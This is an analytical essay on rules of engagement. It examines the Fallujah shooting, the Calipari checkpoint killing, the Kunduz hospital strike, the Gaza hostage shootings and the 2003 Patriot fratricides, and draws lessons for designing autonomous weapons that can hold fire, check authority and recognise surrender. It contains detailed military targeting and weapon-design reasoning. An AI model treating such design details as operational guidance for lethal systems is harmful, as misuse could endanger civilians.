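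This evidence does not rule out gunmen in the crowd. Human Rights Watch's own military analyst accepted that poorly trained men shooting up at a roof in the dark often fire too high. The mayor, who was not there, had heard that supporters of Saddam shot at the school and ran. The next morning soldiers searched the houses opposite and found 25 spent AK-47 cartridges, but these could have been fired on any night, since people in the town fired into the air when the electricity came back. Human Rights Watch interviewed the three soldiers together, with their battalion commander in the room, so their accounts are not independent.

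Human Rights Watch concluded that the troops had used excessive force against a perceived threat. That conclusion seems fair whether or not someone shot at the troops first. Nantz said the shooting lasted thirty seconds and Davidson about a minute, while protesters said ten minutes. The taxi driver's family described one brother shot at home, a second shot while trying to carry him to safety, and a third shot while fetching the car, which would be hard to fit into a minute.

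### Why the two encounters went differently

Hughes met the crowd in Najaf in daylight, and nobody was shooting. In Fallujah it was dark, and people had been firing into the air all evening, which was the kind of trigger Hughes had feared.

Hughes was also standing in front of the crowd and could give the order himself. At the school, a second lieutenant had to decide while his battalion commander, Nantz, was a few minutes' walk away. Nantz could be as restrained as Hughes when soldiers consulted him in time. Earlier that day, soldiers had asked him for permission to return fire coming from near a mosque, and he had refused because the shots were not close enough to endanger them.

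The Americans also understood Najaf better than Fallujah. In an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004), Hughes credited an interpreter from Najaf who had also lived in St. Louis, and mentioned his own earlier work in Haiti. Hefling (2003) reported an American general's statement that Najaf's leading cleric, Ali al-Sistani, had told people not to interfere with the troops, though the Iraqi government denied it. In Fallujah, Nantz complained of having too few translators, and the one Arabic speaker Davidson mentioned at the school was a sniper. The imam of the mosque next door avoided the Americans because his neighbours might take him for a spy.

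Finally, Hughes could walk away, whereas the soldiers in Fallujah were inside their own base at night and would have had to drive out through the crowd. They described their rules of engagement as the "seven S's": shout, shove, smoke, spray, show, strike and shoot. But they had no tear gas or other non-lethal means of crowd control, and they could not shove or strike anybody from a roof behind a seven-foot wall. Smoke had dispersed stone-throwing youths the day before, but it failed in the dark. By ten o'clock, shooting was the only untried step the soldiers could carry out.

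Human Rights Watch blamed the authorities for sending combat troops to do police work without adequate training, translators or equipment. The commanders admitted that they lacked translators, but the criticism about training is more doubtful. Bray said his soldiers had "rehearsed for months preparing for no-fight". Human Rights Watch cited an army inquiry which found that troops of the same division had been badly prepared for peacekeeping in Kosovo, but those troops belonged to another regiment and had served there about three years earlier.

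Close argues in *Neither Pigs Nor Parrots* that combat skills do not carry over directly to peacekeeping and can be fatally counterproductive there. Hughes's soldiers do not fit easily with the strong version of this claim, because they had been fighting in the same city that week and a clear order was enough to make them kneel. However, kneeling for a few minutes is much easier than policing a town for months.

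Two cases cannot prove that kneeling would have worked in Fallujah. One protester there told Human Rights Watch that the crowd had wanted to get into the school and kill the soldiers, and kneeling and smiling might not have stopped them. The outcome in Najaf also does not prove that the order was safe. If the fighters in the mosque had opened fire on the kneeling soldiers, people would remember Hughes as reckless. Journalists are also more likely to write about a gamble like this when it succeeds.

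### Escalation of force at checkpoints

At checkpoints in Iraq the main danger was car bombs, and US forces developed a sequence called escalation of force. Soldiers first signal to the driver with signs, gestures, a spotlight or a laser. If the car keeps coming, they fire a warning shot, then shoot at its tyres or engine to disable it, and only then shoot to kill. They may skip steps if the threat is immediate.

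The early steps help sort innocent drivers from attackers. Suppose one driver in a thousand at a checkpoint is a bomber, and one innocent driver in twenty misses the light signal. Of a thousand drivers, about 50 innocent ones and one bomber drive on, so a car that ignores the signal is still almost certainly harmless. If four out of five of those innocent drivers then stop at the warning shot, ten remain alongside the bomber, and the chance that a car still moving is hostile rises from about 2 percent to 9 percent. But this only works if drivers have time to react to each step. If the warning shot comes half a second after the signal, nearly all 50 will still be moving, and the gunner will think they have ignored two warnings.

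Something like this may have happened on the night of 4 March 2005. Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, was escorting the journalist Giuliana Sgrena to Baghdad airport after her kidnappers released her. American soldiers had blocked a ramp onto the airport road to let the US ambassador's convoy through, and communications trouble kept them there after it had passed. A machine-gunner fired on the Italians' car and killed Calipari.

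The American investigators and the Italian government disagreed about what happened. According to the US report, partly reposted in Grillotalpa's *Verbale Calipari* (2005), the car was doing about 50 miles an hour and did not slow down for a spotlight, a laser or warning shots. DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'* (2005) records that the investigators called the death unintentional, found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary action. Italy's representatives on the inquiry refused to sign the report. The Italian government's report put the speed at 40 to 50 kilometres an hour (25 to 31 miles an hour), said that no signs marked the roadblock, and disputed that the soldiers had given proper warning. It also considered the killing unintentional, but suggested that tense and inexperienced soldiers had fired on instinct.

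The disputed speed of the car matters because it determines how long the driver had to respond. A car doing 50 miles an hour covers 100 metres in about four and a half seconds and needs roughly half that distance to stop. At the speeds the Italians gave, the same stretch takes between seven and nine seconds. The driver had to notice the light, realise it was meant for him and brake. The gunner was working both the spotlight and the machine gun. So even if the American account is entirely right, the driver had very little time to respond to one step before the next began.

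Human Rights Watch (2005) complained that the army still had not taken basic precautions at checkpoints. Its military analyst, Marc Garlasco, accepted that the soldiers were in real danger but said, "These risks should not be transferred to civilians." Signs and obstacles farther up the road to slow cars would have helped both soldiers and civilians.

An automated checkpoint would need minimum waiting times written into its rules. Otherwise its software could signal, warn and fire within a second and log every step as completed.

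### New rules for a weapon that can only watch or fire

After a change in the rules of engagement, a weapon can take only actions that the new rules permit and its hardware can perform. An armed drone built for combat can watch, fly away or fire. Under rules for handling a crowd, it can usually only watch or fly away, which is enough if it has nobody to protect. A gun guarding 150 soldiers in a school cannot leave, and if it has no loudspeaker, light or barrier, its commander will be under pressure to let it shoot.

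Before deploying an autonomous weapon, planners can list the threats it is likely to meet under each set of rules it might receive, and check whether it has a permitted response to each threat short of lethal force. Waiting should count as a response, with a time limit. A machine can often wait longer than a soldier because losing it costs only money, but waiting can still endanger the people it is protecting.

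An armed robot would have difficulty copying Hughes's gesture. A kneeling soldier visibly makes himself more vulnerable, but a robot that lowers its gun can raise it again almost instantly, and a frightened crowd has no reason to trust it. It would probably be better to keep the robot out of the crowd's sight and send a person to talk.

If a system has no suitable action under new rules, its commander should withdraw it before the rules take effect. In Fallujah, the soldiers were due to leave the school the morning after the shooting.

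## The Kunduz hospital strike and its two sets of permissions

Early on 3 October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz while supporting American special forces who had stayed in one place longer than planned. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 staff of Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which ran the hospital. The crew had meant to hit a building about 400 metres away.

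The strike appears to have involved mistaken identity, since no rules of engagement (ROE) in force that night allowed an attack on a working hospital. Investigators also found that the officer who requested the strike had no authority to order it, even against the intended building.

### Two missions after the end of combat

NATO's combat role in Afghanistan officially ended in December 2014. According to Daily Sabah's *Report US troops confused over Afghan mission* (2016), about 10,000 American troops remained, divided between two missions. The NATO-run Resolute Support mission trained, advised and assisted Afghan forces and was not supposed to fight. The US-run Freedom's Sentinel mission hunted what was left of al-Qaeda. General John Campbell commanded both.

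A raid on al-Qaeda was allowed under the second mission but not the first, and helping Afghan troops fight the Taliban was not clearly allowed under either. In 2015, the governor of Kunduz, Omar Safi, emailed Campbell to ask for air support, according to The Intercept's *Death from the Sky*. Campbell replied that the new mandate did not allow close air support for Afghan forces. But Campbell also gave a tactical commander the authority to order strikes before leaving for Washington, where he heard that the city had fallen.

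Colonel Michael Lawhorn, the spokesman for both commands, described the arrangement to The Intercept as a big box marked Resolute Support with Freedom's Sentinel inside it. The Freedom's Sentinel box contained two smaller ones, one for counterterrorism and one also marked Resolute Support. Asked how anyone could tell them apart, Lawhorn conceded, "It's not always clear under what authority an action is taken." He said this was also true of Kunduz.

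The two sets of rules in Beirut applied in different places, the embassy and the airport, but in Kunduz the same soldiers could go from advising to fighting within hours. The Taliban took most of the city on 28 September. Two days later US special forces and their Afghan partners moved into the police chief's compound, where they fought off repeated attacks. One soldier kept asking commanders "how far to go" in helping the Afghans, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Chaos, confusion portrayed in Pentagon report on Kunduz battle* (2016). The soldier's testimony suggests that the commanders responded by asking how far he wanted to go.

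No government had announced, or wanted to announce, that a training mission had turned back into combat. An unnamed Western official quoted by Daily Sabah said the rules were "trapped in the jaws of political confusion about the mission".

### How the crew came to aim at the hospital

MSF had emailed the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials on 29 September, and the Americans confirmed receiving them. The location was also on the US military's no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack.

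On the evening of 2 October, Afghan special forces told the American commander in the compound that they planned to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence agency. They believed the Taliban had occupied the building. The commander agreed to have air support on standby. The aircraft was an AC-130, a propeller-driven gunship that circles its target and fires cannon at it.

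*Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015) reports that the gunship took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call from troops under fire. It left without the normal briefing or the no-strike data. The troops turned out not to need it, so it went to Kunduz. On the way, an electronic failure left the crew unable to send video or exchange emails or other electronic messages, but they could still talk to people on the ground.

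Near the city, the crew thought a missile was targeting them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where their sensors were less accurate. The air controller, who directs strikes for the troops on the ground, gave them the correct coordinates for the intelligence building. But the aircraft's fire-control system matched those coordinates to an open field more than 300 metres from the building.

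The crew then searched by eye for a building that matched the Afghans' description and chose the nearest large one, which was the hospital. The operator of the aircraft's television sensor did notice the right building and said that it might be the target, according to the official summary reprinted in Praz's *Afghanistan, Attack on Kunduz Trauma Centre*, a case study for teaching the law of war. After several attempts to clarify which building the ground commander meant, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital.

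The crew had another chance to catch the error when the gunship returned to its usual orbit and the coordinates lined up with the intelligence building. By then they were fixed on the physical description and did not recheck the coordinates. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) describes them circling for more than an hour and repeatedly asking the ground team for confirmation. But neither the commander nor the controller could see either building, so each confirmation only repeated what the Afghans had told them.

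One minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram Airfield the coordinates of the building they were targeting. These were the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it.

### The calls during the attack

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 shells. Guilhem Molinie, the head of MSF in Afghanistan, was in Kabul and learned of the attack by phone a minute later. He called a special forces contact, who knew of no strikes in the area. The UN then asked its NATO contacts, who knew of none either. *Some in military suspended for deadly Afghan hospital attack* (Burns, O'Donnell and Dilanian, 2015) reports that hospital staff made 18 attempts in all to call or text American and Afghan authorities.

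A special operations officer at Bagram received one of these calls at 2:20, but the headquarters and the ground commander did not understand what was happening until 2:37. If the gunship fired at an even rate, it fired about 120 of its 211 shells during those 17 minutes.

Official accounts differ on whether the calls had any effect. Campbell said that the gunship had already stopped firing by the time the commanders understood what was happening, which would mean the attack ended only because the crew had finished. The summary published five months later credits the ground commander with halting the strike at about 2:38.

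### What MSF disputed

MSF rejected much of the official account. Its staff estimated that the attack lasted at least an hour, not the official 29 minutes. Molinie's logbook entry for 2:53 reads, "Plane still around. Just bombed again." A log written at the time is usually better evidence than memory, but Molinie was in Kabul and depended on what callers told him.

MSF also doubted that the strike was a mistake, and Molinie found it hard to accept "the 100 percent mistake scenario". Afghan officials at first defended the strike, claiming that the Taliban were using the hospital as a base. The Intercept, citing the Associated Press, reported that a senior American special forces officer wrote in his daily report for 2 October that the hospital was under Taliban control and that he planned to clear it. MSF had told a US official the day before that the hospital was full of patients, including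 wounded Taliban.

The officer's report is hard to explain away. However, a joint NATO and Afghan assessment found no evidence that the Taliban had overrun the hospital or that the Americans involved knew what they were hitting. MSF pointed out that the shells struck the main building precisely and left most of the others intact, but a crew that had mistaken the building for its target would have hit it just as precisely. People planning to attack a hospital would also be unlikely to report its true coordinates to headquarters a minute beforehand. An honest mistake by the crew seems the most likely explanation, though it doesn't settle what the Afghans who supplied the description believed.

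The two sides also disagreed about how visible the hospital was. Investigators said it had no internationally recognised emblem, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. Before those findings came out, MSF had written in its own review that two of its flags lay on the roof and that the hospital was one of the only buildings in the city with full electricity. The lights would have made the building stand out, but they would not have been enough to identify it as a hospital.

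MSF called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body that investigates violations of the law of war, but the United States refused any independent investigation. Although Campbell brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan, he commanded both missions, approved the report and decided most of the penalties himself. MSF's objection is therefore strongest on who had permission to do what, because that depended partly on Campbell's own orders.

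When the full report came out in April 2016, Doctors Without Borders published a list of questions it considered unanswered. One was who should have called off an attack by a gunship that had lost essential communications over a densely populated area. Another was what limits applied to US forces in combat, given that American troops were not directly under fire.

### How far the rules were to blame

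Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the ROE and the law of armed conflict. The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command by then, said that an unintentional act could not be a war crime, but MSF rejected intent as the test for a war crime.

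Campbell did not explain in his statement why the ground commander lacked authority, but other details suggest a reason. Headquarters believed that the force on the ground needed air support for immediate protection, but the Americans were in their compound while their Afghan partners carried out a raid. The Intercept reports that the strike was not necessary to protect the force. The commander could apparently have called for fire to save troops under attack, but not to help an Afghan offensive.

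The gunship took off for the first purpose but was then used for the second, and nobody seems to have checked whether the permission still applied. The same confusion appeared in the first public explanation, in which Campbell said that US forces had been under fire. *Campbell provides updates on Kunduz investigation* (Pellerin, 2015) records that he corrected this two days after the strike, saying that the Afghans had asked for air support.

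There is also evidence that the rules mattered less. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty found that none of the soldiers who testified blamed the bombing on confusion about the ROE. But their testimony comes from a heavily redacted report, and soldiers on the ground did not pick out the building. More importantly, people who confidently misread a rule do not report being confused, and the Marine commander in Beirut would probably have said that his rules were clear.

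In the comments that The Washington Times (2016) quotes, Votel described a "fast-moving situation" and young leaders making decisions in combat. The newspaper reported them as an admission that the gap between a "noncombat" role and the reality on the battlefield had caused confusion, which makes them look like stronger evidence than they are. Lawhorn's remark about the boxes is more useful here because it was about authorities.

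After the strike, Campbell ordered extra training on authorities, ROE and tactical guidance for more than 9,000 personnel. That number suggests the problem went beyond one crew and one ground team. But the training was finished by the end of November 2015, and Campbell approved the investigation only on 21 November, so the training may have been a general precaution. A NATO official who worked on the joint inquiry told The Intercept that the earlier ROE had not included the no-strike list and that someone had since added it. If so, the earlier rules had a gap, though Afghan officers said they had noticed no difference.

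If the crew or headquarters had applied the rules of engagement correctly, they would have refused the request, and the hospital would not have been hit even though it had been misidentified. The rules did not lead the crew to the wrong building, and clearer rules would not have fixed the sensors. If the shells had hit the intelligence building instead, few people outside the chain of command would have heard that the commander lacked authority.

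### Which permission applies to a weapon with two missions

An autonomous weapon assigned to two missions would need a rule for deciding which permissions apply. The simplest rule is to allow only what both missions allow. This would have prevented the Kunduz strike, but it would also halt the counterterrorism mission, because a training mission permits almost none of its attacks, and commanders would soon look for ways around the rule.

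It would be better for a human to attach one named authority to each task, along with the facts that authority depends on. The gunship's first task would then have been something like "protect US troops under fire at this location". When the gunship moved to Kunduz, that permission would have ended, and someone would have had to grant another and say whether any Americans there were under attack. The stricter rules would apply only while nobody had named an authority. Troops under fire could lose time waiting for a new permission, so planners should prepare the self-defence permission in advance and let a commander on the ground activate it with a short message.

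The weapon should not choose between the two sets of permissions itself, because software built to complete its task could be biased toward whichever set allowed the attack. Referring the choice to a human would not help much if that human were as unsure as the soldier who asked how far to go.

### Firing without the no-strike list

In the case study, Praz asks students whether the crew should have called off the attack, given that they had no list and their communications system had failed. For a planned strike in a city, with no friendly troops in immediate danger, the answer should be yes. The crew circled for more than an hour, which was enough time to have the list read to them by radio or to ask headquarters for a proper check.

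The right choice is harder to determine when troops are about to be overrun. A gunship that turns back because it has no list of protected sites may leave them to die, and even a complete list does not show every clinic or family home. A human who can see both the target and the troops might reasonably accept the risk of firing without one. An autonomous weapon without the list has no comparable way of recognising a hospital at night, so it should not fire on its own. Designers could enforce this by making its permission to fire lapse when the data are missing.

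The US military's remedy was to load the no-strike database onto aircraft in advance, so that crews depend less on messages after take-off. This is easy to do and would probably have been enough to show the crew the hospital, which had been open since 2011. But a stored list goes out of date and might not include a clinic that opened last week.

Having the list is also not enough, because headquarters at Bagram had it and missed the match. Software could compare a target with every entry almost instantly, but it has to check the right coordinates. The coordinates in the request were those of the intelligence building and would have passed. The check must use the point where the weapon is aimed and allow for error in locating it. While the gunship was eight miles out, its error of more than 300 metres was nearly as large as the distance between the two buildings, so no check made from there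 could have reliably distinguished them.

The crew also had two ways of finding the target, the grid coordinates and the description, and these pointed to different buildings once the crew were back in their usual orbit. Designers can program a weapon to hold fire when such a disagreement arises, until a human resolves it. That human needs an independent way to check the target, whereas the ground commander in Kunduz relied mainly on what the Afghans told him.

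## Surrendering hostages shot by soldiers in Gaza, 2023

On 15 December 2023, an Israeli soldier in Gaza City opened fire on three Israeli hostages standing 38 metres away. Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz had escaped their Hamas captors five days earlier, and they came out shirtless with a white cloth on a stick. They could signal to the soldiers directly, whereas staff at the Kunduz hospital could reach the gunship only by phoning distant officials.

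The soldiers had received no new order that morning, but what they were allowed to do changed when men they took for enemy fighters showed that they wanted to surrender. That should have protected the men even if they had been fighters.

### Five days of signals

The first signal came on 10 December in Shejaiya, a neighbourhood where the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were fighting Hamas. According to the IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), soldiers at a tunnel exit found a note with "Help" written in Hebrew, next to a Hamas operative's identity card. They thought Hamas had left the note to lure them into an ambush.

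The same day, soldiers of the Golani Brigade sent a dog with a camera into a building, and gunmen inside shot it. During the fight the soldiers heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected another trick, pulled back, and directed helicopter and tank fire at the building. The captors died, and the hostages probably escaped afterwards.

On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building about 200 metres from where the men would die. Troops treated the building as a trap because blue barrels stood nearby, and they had found explosives in such barrels elsewhere in Shejaiya. Fabian (2023) reports in *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* that the dog's camera had recorded the hostages' voices, but troops did not recover it until 18 December.

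### The shootings

At 9:42 a.m. on 15 December, a sniper in a house saw the three men through the branches of a tree, according to Ynetnews. The army had designated the area "red" and closed it to Gazan civilians, so soldiers suspected anyone they saw there of being a fighter. Images the army later examined showed the men standing with the white flag for 20 to 30 seconds where the sniper fired on them. The sniper killed two of them and shouted "Terrorists!" Haim was wounded and ran into a building.

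Commanders ordered the troops to hold their fire. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard someone shouting in Hebrew, "They are shooting at me." He repeated the order and called back, "Come toward us." Haim came out, and two soldiers shot and killed him. The inquiry found that the two soldiers had not heard the order because of noise from a nearby tank. Ynetnews reports that some soldiers were also wearing earplugs.

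Early accounts differed. *3 hostages killed in Gaza by Israeli troops were shirtless* (Frankel, Jobain and Magdy, 2023) relayed Israeli newspaper reports that soldiers had followed Haim into the building, but the final inquiry does not mention a pursuit. The IDF (2023) spokesman said at a briefing that the company commander gave the cease-fire order, while the written findings say the battalion commander gave the second order. All the official versions agree that the order was given but did not reach everyone.

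### Why the signals failed

Some of the evidence never reached the soldiers in the house. Commanders knew that Hamas was probably holding hostages in Shejaiya, and had prevented strikes on suspected locations. Special forces were on standby in case a unit found a building with hostages inside. But Ynetnews reports that the two brigades involved failed to share critical information, and that nobody told front-line soldiers what to do if they met a hostage. *Initial IDF probe* (Fabian, 2023) reports that the army had never considered that hostages might be walking around a battlefield.

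Soldiers saw the evidence that did reach them as deception because Hamas fighters in Shejaiya wore civilian clothes and walked unarmed between buildings where they had left weapons. Some apparently unarmed people had also turned out to be suicide bombers. The Jerusalem Post reports that the sniper admitted seeing the white flag but believed it was a trap.

Each suspicion was understandable on its own, but nobody put the dismissed reports together. Combined, they included a note, voices and a sign giving the number three, all before three men appeared. Hamas could have staged all of that, but the chance that the men were real hostages was high enough to justify asking a question before shooting. Software could help by keeping a dismissed report open and showing it to an analyst again when a similar one comes in.

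The sniper also said that local commanders had given him extra instructions to treat a suspicious person who came as close as 38 metres as a threat. If so, the commanders had widened the meaning of "hostile" on the spot, much as the Canadian commander did in Somalia. The high command rejected the sniper's reading, because he had seen no weapon and a bare chest made a hidden bomb unlikely. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concluded that the army could have prevented the deaths but found no malice, and the army took no immediate action against the soldiers.

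Haim's death had a separate cause. The battalion commander rightly decided to hold fire, but two of his soldiers did not know about the order. He called Haim out before everyone had confirmed it, and unknowingly drew him into those soldiers' line of fire. With automated weapons, a commander could wait for each weapon to acknowledge the order before telling anyone to come out, and would have to assume that any weapon that did not reply could still fire.

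### What counts as surrender

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, protects anyone "who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. This includes a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The word "should" means that an attacker is still to blame for overlooking what a reasonable soldier would have noticed.

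The treaty does not say which gestures count as surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues that no list could. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* notes that states disagree even on the white flag. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical care.

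The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably judge such behaviour in context, which is one reason it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The meaning of a gesture does depend on context, but in Shejaiya the context misled the soldiers. Someone who knew nothing of Hamas's tricks would probably have seen three half-dressed men with a white flag. Many other attempts to surrender seem to have worked, though, since the Jerusalem Post notes that Israel had taken more than 700 Hamas members into custody.

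### Sparrow's argument

Would it be ethical to deploy an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender? Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, a philosopher's article on that question, leaves the law to lawyers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may attack people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets must therefore be able to tell what people are doing, as well as who they are.
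3. Signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon must work out what people intend.
4. Some people fake surrender, so the weapon must also tell sincere intentions from false ones.
5. Machines will probably be unable to do all this reliably for years, perhaps decades.
6. Using such weapons is therefore ethically doubtful wherever targets might surrender, unless a human can do the recognising.

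The part about eyesight is the most dated. Software has become far better at recognising objects and postures since 2015, and it should no longer find it very difficult to recognise a white cloth at 38 metres in good light, though smoke or a tree can still hide the cloth. But the sniper also saw the flag and misunderstood what it meant, which is the problem in the third and fourth premises.

In Sparrow's account, a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intends the enemy to see this, and intends the signal to be so clear that missing it would be negligent. The hostages were not fighting, but taking off their shirts and carrying a white flag served the same purpose of making their signal unmistakable.

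Sparrow accepts that a machine could do this in principle, and considers four ways around the problem until one can:

- **Human permission.** The weapon asks a person before each attack. This gives up much of the point of autonomy, since the weapon can no longer attack when communications fail. In Shejaiya it would have helped only if that person had been less convinced of a trap than the sniper was.
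- **Limited targets.** The weapon might attack only people who are firing, and such a weapon would have spared the hostages. Sparrow objects that enemies would simply stop shooting when it came near. Fighters in Shejaiya, who already hid their weapons between attacks, would have adapted easily.
- **Surrender beacons.** Troops could carry a transmitter that tells weapons they have surrendered. The hostages had no such device, and neither would most militias.
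- **Limited settings.** Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, which software might recognise. Sparrow finds this option the most promising, but it excludes infantry fighting in cities.

Sparrow also distinguishes weapons by how long they operate after launch. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders during that time, he calls the ship's destruction a tragedy but not a war crime. Whoever fired the torpedo could check the target first. Nobody can do that for a weapon that searches a wide area for weeks, and Sparrow says he remains "conflicted" about such use.

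Part of his difficulty is that the ban on ordering that there be no survivors can be read in two ways. It may forbid only a deliberate refusal to accept surrender, or it may require armies to preserve the chance to surrender. The second reading would rule out many weapons that operate for long periods. The ICRC thinks that using weapons that cannot recognize surrender could violate the ban, particularly if they are used in swarms.

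### Waiting, and comparing machines with soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the sniper feared for his life, whereas a machine does not have to shoot to save itself. This reply is weaker when the weapon is guarding soldiers, like those in the Fallujah school.

Even a weapon on guard has some time before an approaching person reaches it. A man walking at an ordinary pace takes about 27 seconds to cover 38 metres, though a runner could take six or seven. Halevi said that soldiers who heard the Hebrew shouts should have waited a second and shouted a question back. A weapon with a loudspeaker and current language software could do the same. An attacker who had memorised "help" might struggle with a question about his home town, but a wounded hostage might also fail to answer, so the weapon should never treat silence as proof of hostility.

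Another reply is that human soldiers fail too, as they did in Shejaiya. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines need only do as well as soldiers actually do. Sparrow answers that we already expect soldiers to do better than their current average, because some are careless. He describes two stricter standards. A machine might have to match a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check for surrender, or it might have to be nearly perfect, since people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked.

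Arkin's standard is attractive because a machine that did better than real soldiers would save lives. But applying it requires knowing how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering, and armies do not reliably find out. The IDF investigated in Shejaiya after noticing that one of the dead looked unusual. Frankel and colleagues note several earlier Palestinian reports of Israeli soldiers firing on civilians who were trying to flee.

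The standard of reasonable effort seems fairer because people who surrender to a machine deserve at least the care that a soldier owes them. In this case, Halevi said that with no immediate threat and no clear enemy, the soldiers should have confirmed who the men were before firing. A machine that skipped this check would fail the standard even if its overall record were better than the average soldier's.

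### Perfidy

Perfidy means pretending to have a protected status, for example by feigning surrender, to betray an enemy who respects it. The law of war forbids it because fake surrenders make soldiers less willing to accept real ones. The law does allow soldiers to cease fire in the hope that the enemy will overlook them.

Perfidy, such as faking surrender, is a particular problem for machines because a surrender signal has to be public. Frightened people can use the signal only if they know it, and then anyone who wants to cheat knows it too. If a weapon reliably spares everyone who raises their hands, fighters can raise their hands until it leaves, so faking becomes more useful as the weapon gets better at recognizing surrender.

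Programming the weapon to discount signs of surrender could repeat the mistake made in Shejaiya. Sparrow points out that even if a unit has faked surrender once, an attacker needs strong grounds to conclude that it is doing so again. Software that treated white flags as traps after a few ambushes would lack those grounds and could attack people who were really surrendering.

Someone also has to take the people surrendering into custody, which most weapons cannot do. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* separates the attempt to surrender from its processing and completion, and Haim died between the attempt and the completion. Sparrow argues that if no human unit is near enough to take custody, people who surrendered to a machine may eventually be entitled to rejoin the fight. Armies might then distrust even sincere surrenders to machines.

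A weapon can hold its fire without treating the surrender signal as genuine. It can keep its gun trained on the group, tell them to stop where they are, and call for soldiers to collect them. Someone faking surrender might gain time or escape, but the weapon would be ready if they attacked. The soldiers who collect the prisoners would still be in danger.

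## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, and the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Unlike the soldiers in Shejaiya, who misread three men they could see carrying a white flag, the Patriot crews saw only symbols on a screen.

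The crews mostly followed their rules of engagement. But the software, its settings and the training were all designed for heavy missile attack, while many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq and Kuwait.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for its crew. When the radar detects an object, the software follows its path, called a track, and classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification depends on how the object flies and on whether it answers the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded question to which equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. A missing reply may only mean that the equipment is broken.

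*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a human must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a human stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are harder to tell apart, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. The Army allowed it in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not keep up with each step of a ballistic missile engagement. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war.

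### Free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders also use three standard weapon control orders, which amount to very simple rules of engagement:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

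Software can easily follow these orders because each one specifies which identification labels permit an attack. Changing the order from "free" to "tight" immediately bars attacks on all unidentified aircraft.

But the orders depend on the software labelling aircraft correctly. They also allow self-defence, so even under weapons hold a battery may fire at a friendly jet that it has mislabelled as a missile heading for its radar.

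### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The aircraft had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew checked for an IFF reply and got none. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The board found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but that the rules were not robust enough.

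The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software development contributes to military accidents, says the pilot destroyed the battery, but FlightGlobal mentions only an attack on the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

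Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the software in automatic mode. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to allow a second look at each target.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it began searching with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

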